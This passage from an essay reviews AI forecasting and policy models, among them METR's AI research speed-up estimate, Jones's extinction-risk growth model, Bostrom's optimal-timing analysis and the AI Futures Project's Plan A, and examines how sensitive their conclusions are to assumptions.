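All of them now expect a *superhuman AI researcher* in 2027, meaning an AI that could replace a company's entire research staff. In August even Kokotajlo had given it only a 50% chance before 2029. They also see a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top human experts at virtually all intellectual tasks before 2028. They said METR's report was the biggest single cause of the change, so in this case they gave the evidence more weight than the model.

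The update contains half a dozen new calculations, with dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. The earliest date comes from keeping the AI Futures Model and discarding every simulated run that doesn't match METR's estimate, which leaves only runs that were very unlikely under the model. Those runs are a good guide if the model was right about how AI research works and wrong about some inputs, but a poor one if its structure was the problem, and the authors don't know which it was. Several of the other calculations extrapolate Anthropic's reports about itself, so they aren't independent of each other or of METR's estimate.

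Outsiders can't check that estimate very well. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR was free to publish its conclusions and to say that there were redactions. It acknowledged that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and it would not have been surprised by a true speed-up anywhere from 1.3x to 3x.

Two critics offered other explanations for the acceleration. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (nostalgebraist, 2024), a running thread of comments by the blogger from the Bio Anchors debate, pointed out that OpenAI's models had started improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning. Anthropic's models showed a similar jump in late 2025. The later jump may be the same one-off improvement arriving a year later, and nobody credited AI assistance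 for the first one. If so, the AI Futures Model may not have missed by much. *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) argued that more computing power for experiments probably explains some of the acceleration. It added that faster AI research is weak evidence that AI will soon match experts in other fields, where data may be harder to collect.

Cotra (2026) reached a conclusion close to the team's. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, she wrote that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Six years earlier, her model had put transformative AI around 2050. She hadn't worked on METR's report, but she works at METR, and Kokotajlo and Lifland commented on her draft, so her agreement is weaker evidence than an outsider's would be.

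### Who could check these models?

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) calls for people outside the forecasting teams to challenge the core assumptions of influential AI models, publish sensitivity analyses, and compare predictions with outcomes. It also calls for forecasting institutions to be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. It compares this scrutiny with what climate and macroeconomic models routinely receive. The review comes from RAND, where Hodges and Bankes had complained about untested combat models. Crox's report card on Davidson's model, titotal's critique and Kwa's rebuild are early examples of such scrutiny, and all three were more informative than another forecast would have been.

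The review is less careful about independence when it interprets the forecasts themselves. It treats the shift towards earlier dates as a stronger signal because the shift appears in expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power. But survey respondents and traders can read the models, and modellers read each other's work. Lifland, for example, started from Karnofsky's date of 2060 and was later influenced by colleagues with earlier dates, so similar forecasts may partly reflect the same source.

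Sarma and colleagues thank both Cotra and Kokotajlo for feedback. They also disclose that language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did most of the drafting, while people directed, checked and revised the text. Neither fact makes the recommendation wrong, but anyone who follows it will have to recruit from outside a very small group in which the forecasters, their critics and their reviewers comment on each other's drafts.

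## Models behind proposals to pause, pace or race

Even a perfect forecast of when superhuman AI will arrive would not settle whether governments should speed up, slow down or stop its development, because that also depends on what people stand to gain and lose and how they value those things. A modeller who wants to recommend a policy has to put numbers on how much an extra year of life is worth compared with extra income, how much the next century matters compared with this one, and how much, if at all, people who haven't been born yet count. Each of these numbers is a further researcher degree of freedom.

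The rail agency has the same problem when it goes from forecasting trips to recommending the line. Suppose the line costs $800 million and brings benefits of $40 million a year for 60 years. If the agency discounts future benefits at 3% a year, they are worth $1.1 billion today, and the city should build the line. At 7% they are worth $560 million, and it shouldn't. Both calculations use the same ridership forecast. In twenty years the city can count the passengers, but it can't use the count to check whether 3% was the right rate. Pindyck objected to climate models partly for this reason. Still, a reader who can't judge a ridership forecast can have a view about how much the future matters, and can redo the calculation with another rate.

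### How much extinction risk is growth worth?

The economist Charles Jones built a very simple model of the choice. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, a working paper that a journal published the next year, supposes that society can run an advanced AI for *T* years. Each year raises consumption per person by *g*, say 10%, and brings a probability δ that everyone dies. To keep the mathematics easy, Jones treats all the growth and risk as happening at once, after which the survivors keep their new standard of living forever. Expected welfare is then proportional to

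e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT))

where *u* is the *utility function*, which converts consumption into well-being and sets death at zero:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1 − γ), or ū + ln c if γ = 1

The parameter γ sets how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, doubling consumption always adds the same amount of well-being, no matter how rich people already are. If γ is greater than 1, well-being can't rise above ū, however much people consume.

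The best plan is to run the AI until

v(c) = g / δ

where *v* is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 and consumption at about $40,000, so *v* is now about 6. It rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose by dying and less to gain from another pay rise.

Suppose the risk is 1% a year, so that g/δ is 10. The AI should run until *v* has risen from 6 to 10. If γ = 1, v = 6 + ln c (where today's consumption is 1), so ln c must reach 4, which means consumption must grow 55-fold. That takes 40 years, with a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ = 2, v = 7c − 1, so consumption only has to reach 11/7, or 1.57 times today's level. That takes four and a half years, with a 4% chance of extinction.

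| γ | Consumption grows to | Years of use | Chance of extinction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 55 times today's | 40 | 33% |
| 1.5 | 2.3 times | 8 | 8% |
| 2 | 1.6 times | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 1.3 times | 2.4 | 2% |

Jones calculated every row except the one for γ = 1.5, which follows from the same formula. *Modifying Jones AI Dilemma Model*, which reworks the paper, reports that people's measured γ is around 1.5.

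If the risk is 2% a year instead, g/δ falls to 5, which is below 6, so the best choice is never to run the AI, whatever the value of γ. The best choice changes at a risk of about 1.7% a year. Jones calls the 1% and 2% figures "completely made up", so the answer depends on a number that nobody knows to within a percentage point. He reports this sensitivity as the first of his main findings.

A second model gives the largest one-off risk of extinction worth accepting in return for AI, when the alternative is growth of 2% a year and a life expectancy of 100 years. With γ = 2, the limit is 4.9% if AI brings growth of 10%, and only 7.1% if it brings infinite consumption immediately, because of the ceiling on well-being. If AI that brings 10% growth also halves death rates, the limit rises to 29%, because the ceiling doesn't apply to extra years of life.

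Valuing the future more highly can raise or lower the limit. When Jones cuts the discount rate almost to zero in the infinite-consumption case, the limit falls from 7.1% to 3.1% if death rates stay the same, because extinction would destroy more value. If AI halves death rates, the limit rises from 30% to 91%, because every later generation benefits from longer lives.

The conclusion of Jones's paper is about which assumptions matter, and Jones writes that the paper isn't meant to provide "a sharp answer" on whether to shut AI down. The use is generative because the conclusion depends on the model's output. If changing γ had made no difference, Jones would have had to write something else.

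Jones does not describe in the paper what he thought about AI risk before he built the models, though the dates help a little. Markus' Academy (2025) summarises a lecture in which he presented two models of the choice in May 2023, six months before the working paper. His approach to valuing life is older, and in 2016 he used it to argue that richer societies may want to slow growth for safety. So he didn't invent the approach to reach a conclusion about AI, though he could probably have guessed that the curvature would matter.

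Jones's choice of γ seems to have depended partly on its consequences. With γ at 1 or below, any risk short of certain extinction is worth taking for infinite consumption. Jones finds this "unappealing" and notes that economists mostly use higher values. Philosophers often reject a principle because of what it implies, and Jones does so openly. But anyone who picks γ to avoid a reckless answer can't then cite the model as independent support for caution.

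Jones also treats the certain death of 10% of people as equally bad as a 10% chance that everyone dies. He acknowledges that many people would think the chance of everyone dying is much worse, and that counting it as worse could lower all the limits.

### Whose lives count

The philosopher Nick Bostrom asks a similar question but mostly about length of life. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, looks for the launch date that gives people alive today the most expected years of life. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. With it, medicine could keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the only choice is between launching now and never, launching is better whenever the probability *x* of universal death satisfies

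(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which means any risk below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

Waiting makes sense if safety research reduces the risk in the meantime. Let *p₀* be the risk today and *r* the rate at which it falls. Let *m₀* be the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40) and *m₁* the rate after a successful one (1/1,400). The best time to wait is

t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

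or zero if the part in square brackets is 1 or less. Some results from this formula:

| Risk today | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | launch now | launch now | 7 months |
| 20% | launch now | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | launch now | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years |

In the middle column, every wait ends when the risk has fallen to about 19%. At that point, another year of research would lower the risk by about two percentage points, but the harm from ordinary deaths during that year would roughly cancel out the benefit.

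Across many variations of his model, Bostrom finds that the best delay is usually short. He varies today's risk from 1% to 99%, makes AGI available in 0, 5, 10 or 20 years, and discounts later years of life at rates such as 1.5% and 3%. He also tries making life after superintelligence twice as good as now, and giving extra weight to the worst off, who tend to have fewer years left and so benefit from an earlier launch.

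The most detailed version of Bostrom's model assumes that safety research speeds up once researchers have the actual system to study, then slows down as they use up the easy ideas. This leads to his advice, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means reaching AGI quickly, then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment. The advice to pause relies heavily on the assumed burst of progress, for which Bostrom gives a plausible argument but no data.

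Changing whose lives count reverses the advice. If what matters is the survival of humanity, including all future generations, deaths from old age during the wait hardly matter, and the main danger of waiting is that some other disaster might wipe everyone out first. If the chance of that is 0.1% a year and research reduces AI risk by 10% a year, the best plan is to wait until AI risk falls to 0.9%. With a starting risk of 20%, that means waiting 29 years instead of 8 months.

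Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* counts only "existing people", as its subtitle says. A footnote mentions that his own 2003 paper found that very long delays could be best if future people count. His tables vary nearly every assumption except whether future people count. When he posted the paper on a forum, he explained that he had left out the analysis that would count them because the text was already too long, and that it might never get done. He also recommended "not fixating too much on all the specific numbers".

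Bostrom's results also depend on how he values very long lives. He allows for people valuing each extra year less than the one before, using a curvature of 0.26 from health economics. In the now-or-never comparison, that lowers the acceptable risk only from 97% to 93%, but a curvature of 0.9 would lower it to 30%. Health economists can't have observed anyone choosing between 40 years and 1,400, so applying their figure to such long lives extrapolates far beyond their data. Bostrom also discusses the view that living much beyond seventy adds little to a life. He concedes that this view would make the best delay significantly longer, but argues that it reflects the poor health of old people today.

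Critics objected to the paper's conclusion and its presentation. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, interpreted the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, which he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. A commenter in an online discussion thought a reasonable paper would have put its main assumptions up front. A respondent answered that they were in the title, and added that governments usually count even fewer people because they care relatively little about foreigners. This describes politics fairly, but it doesn't justify leaving out future people.

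Other people's summaries of the paper also left out the caveats. Clark (2026) covered it in *Import AI 445* under the headline "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it".

Bostrom doesn't say whether he favoured a fast approach before he built the models. His earlier work on future generations pointed towards caution, so he doesn't seem to be defending a lifelong preference for speed, but he could have changed his mind first and built the models later. By contrast, Binder's 2021 post *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* describes being surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, which is some evidence that the model came first. The post also warned that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even more risk, which is roughly how Bostrom's calculation differs from one that counts future generations.

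### AI 2040: Plan A

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, the team behind *AI 2027*, published a second long scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, which it describes as "a recommendation, not a prediction". In it, the United States and China agree to inspect each other's data centres and limit how capable AI systems may become. In the mid-2030s they pause at roughly the level of top human experts and use those systems to work out how to make more powerful ones safe. Superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The team already had the AI Futures Model for forecasting dates, but it also had to estimate how much the rules would slow AI and how much computing power a government could hide.

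The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* describes how writing a scenario, then still in progress, changed a policy plan without the use of equations. The team started out wanting the two countries to agree to a pause before either had a superhuman coder. While writing, they noticed that each side would need technology to check that the other was complying, and that much of this technology didn't exist. They added a crash programme to the plan to develop it, and made verification a higher priority in their own policy work.

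This method is better for finding missing steps in a plan than for rejecting one. Scott Alexander explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the scenario assumes America makes only good choices. An author who finds a hole in the plan can therefore usually fill it with another good choice, much as the rail agency can raise the rail share until the total passes. The main restriction is that China must act in its own interest, which is why the authors spent so much effort on the possibility of cheating. They acknowledge that being able to write a plausible success story is only a minimum standard, and that writing one can make its authors overconfident.

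Quantitative modelling seems to have mattered most for how long the slowdown can last. Alexander writes that inspectors could track down about 98.5% of existing AI chips. The team calculated that China would need more than a decade to build a dangerous system in secret with the other 1.5%, so the delay shouldn't be much longer than that. It isn't clear from his account whether an early calculation set this limit or a later one justified it.

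The limit depends on how much a shortage of chips slows AI research. In *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, posted the day after the launch, the AI Futures Project gave its best guess that a tenfold cut in computing power makes the takeoff 6 times slower, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8. If the same pattern holds for larger cuts, a project with 1.5% of the chips would be about 26 times slower, with a range of 10 to 45. If an unrestricted takeoff would last six months, the secret project would need about 13 years, with a range of 5 to 22. A cheater who needed only 5 years would finish well before 2040. The AI Futures Project calls this modelling central to any policy that limits computing power, and adds that its team members had different intuitions about secret projects.

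Other numbers are closer to illustration. Alexander writes that the scenario's superintelligence arrives so soon after the handover to trusted AI systems "just for narrative flow", and that if the AIs needed until 2100 to be sure of safety, they should take that long. The team calls its economic model "relatively scrappy" and describes no part of the plan that depended on it. The changelog also lists updates to the supplements as late as September, according to Timewell's *AI 2040 forecast explained* (2026).

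The main rival to Plan A is an indefinite halt, which the AI Futures Project calls Plan S. In the forum discussion of the project's *AI 2040*, one author wrote that Plan S "might even be better than Plan A". A critic proposed a version in which governments destroy the factories that make AI chips, so that nobody could restart the race quickly. The reply was that the team has models of AI progress and of secret projects for such cases, but it wasn't obvious which plan would do better.

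The choice between the two depends heavily on how long an agreement would last. If it has a 5% chance of collapsing each year, it has a 60% chance of lasting ten years but only an 8% chance of lasting fifty, which favours using the time quickly. If the chance is 1% a year, the figures are 90% and 61%, and a long halt looks much better. Alexander points out that the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years, while the American–Russian treaties on nuclear weapons lasted decades. The team has published estimates of how likely the deal is to collapse, and lists a more serious study of past agreements as future work.

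Another criticism, from the researcher Tom Davidson, is that Plan A slows algorithms but lets companies keep adding chips, so they would have far more computing power to race with if the deal broke down. Plan A calls for both sides to be able to destroy the new data centres if that happens, but acknowledges that limiting chips instead would be easier to enforce.

The recommendation itself changed within weeks. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) report that Kokotajlo said in an interview recorded in late July that the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it, partly because Chinese progress largely depends on American progress. He doesn't attribute the change to a model. The project published proposals for domestic regulation on 5 August, according to the references in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a later paper on pacing AI. By the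 time he spoke to Lawfare, Kokotajlo had also changed his estimate of how likely policymakers are to adopt Plan A.

### What each plan is compared with

Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if governments follow Plan A. He compares this to playing Russian roulette with everyone, but thinks the alternatives are worse. In Jones's model with γ = 2, a 15% risk is too high if AI brings only wealth, but acceptable if it also halves death rates.

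The three comparisons use different baselines, though. Jones compares using AI with a world that keeps growing safely without it. Bostrom compares it with a world in which everyone now alive soon dies. For Kokotajlo, the alternative is mostly an uncontrolled race to superintelligence. Each baseline is reasonable for some decision, but each makes a different level of risk look acceptable, just as a new drug can look like good value when the older drug is left out of the comparison. For a president who could stop AI worldwide, Jones's comparison is more relevant than Kokotajlo's.

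### Do illustrative models need an independent origin?

Jones and Bostrom could both reply that it doesn't matter whether their conclusions came before their models, because the models only illustrate how assumptions lead to conclusions. Keynes and Mill would agree. A reader can check Jones's arithmetic or add a row to the table, whatever Jones believed beforehand.

That reply covers nearly everything in Jones's paper, since he varies the inputs that reverse the answer and recommends nothing. It covers less of Bostrom's. He writes that the analysis doesn't imply support for any particular policy, but he also offers a slogan for anyone who wants a practical upshot. The slogan holds only if current people alone count. As with any sensitivity table, the author can choose which assumptions to vary based on a conclusion he already holds.

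Readers can't check the most important numbers in Plan A with a few lines of algebra. The two governments would sign the deal relying on the claim that a secret project would need more than a decade. That claim is empirical, and it depends on judgements about smuggling, inspection and the speed of software progress. The deal was wanted before the means of verifying it had been worked out, so it would help to know the first estimate for a secret project, and what Plan A would have recommended if that estimate had been three years.
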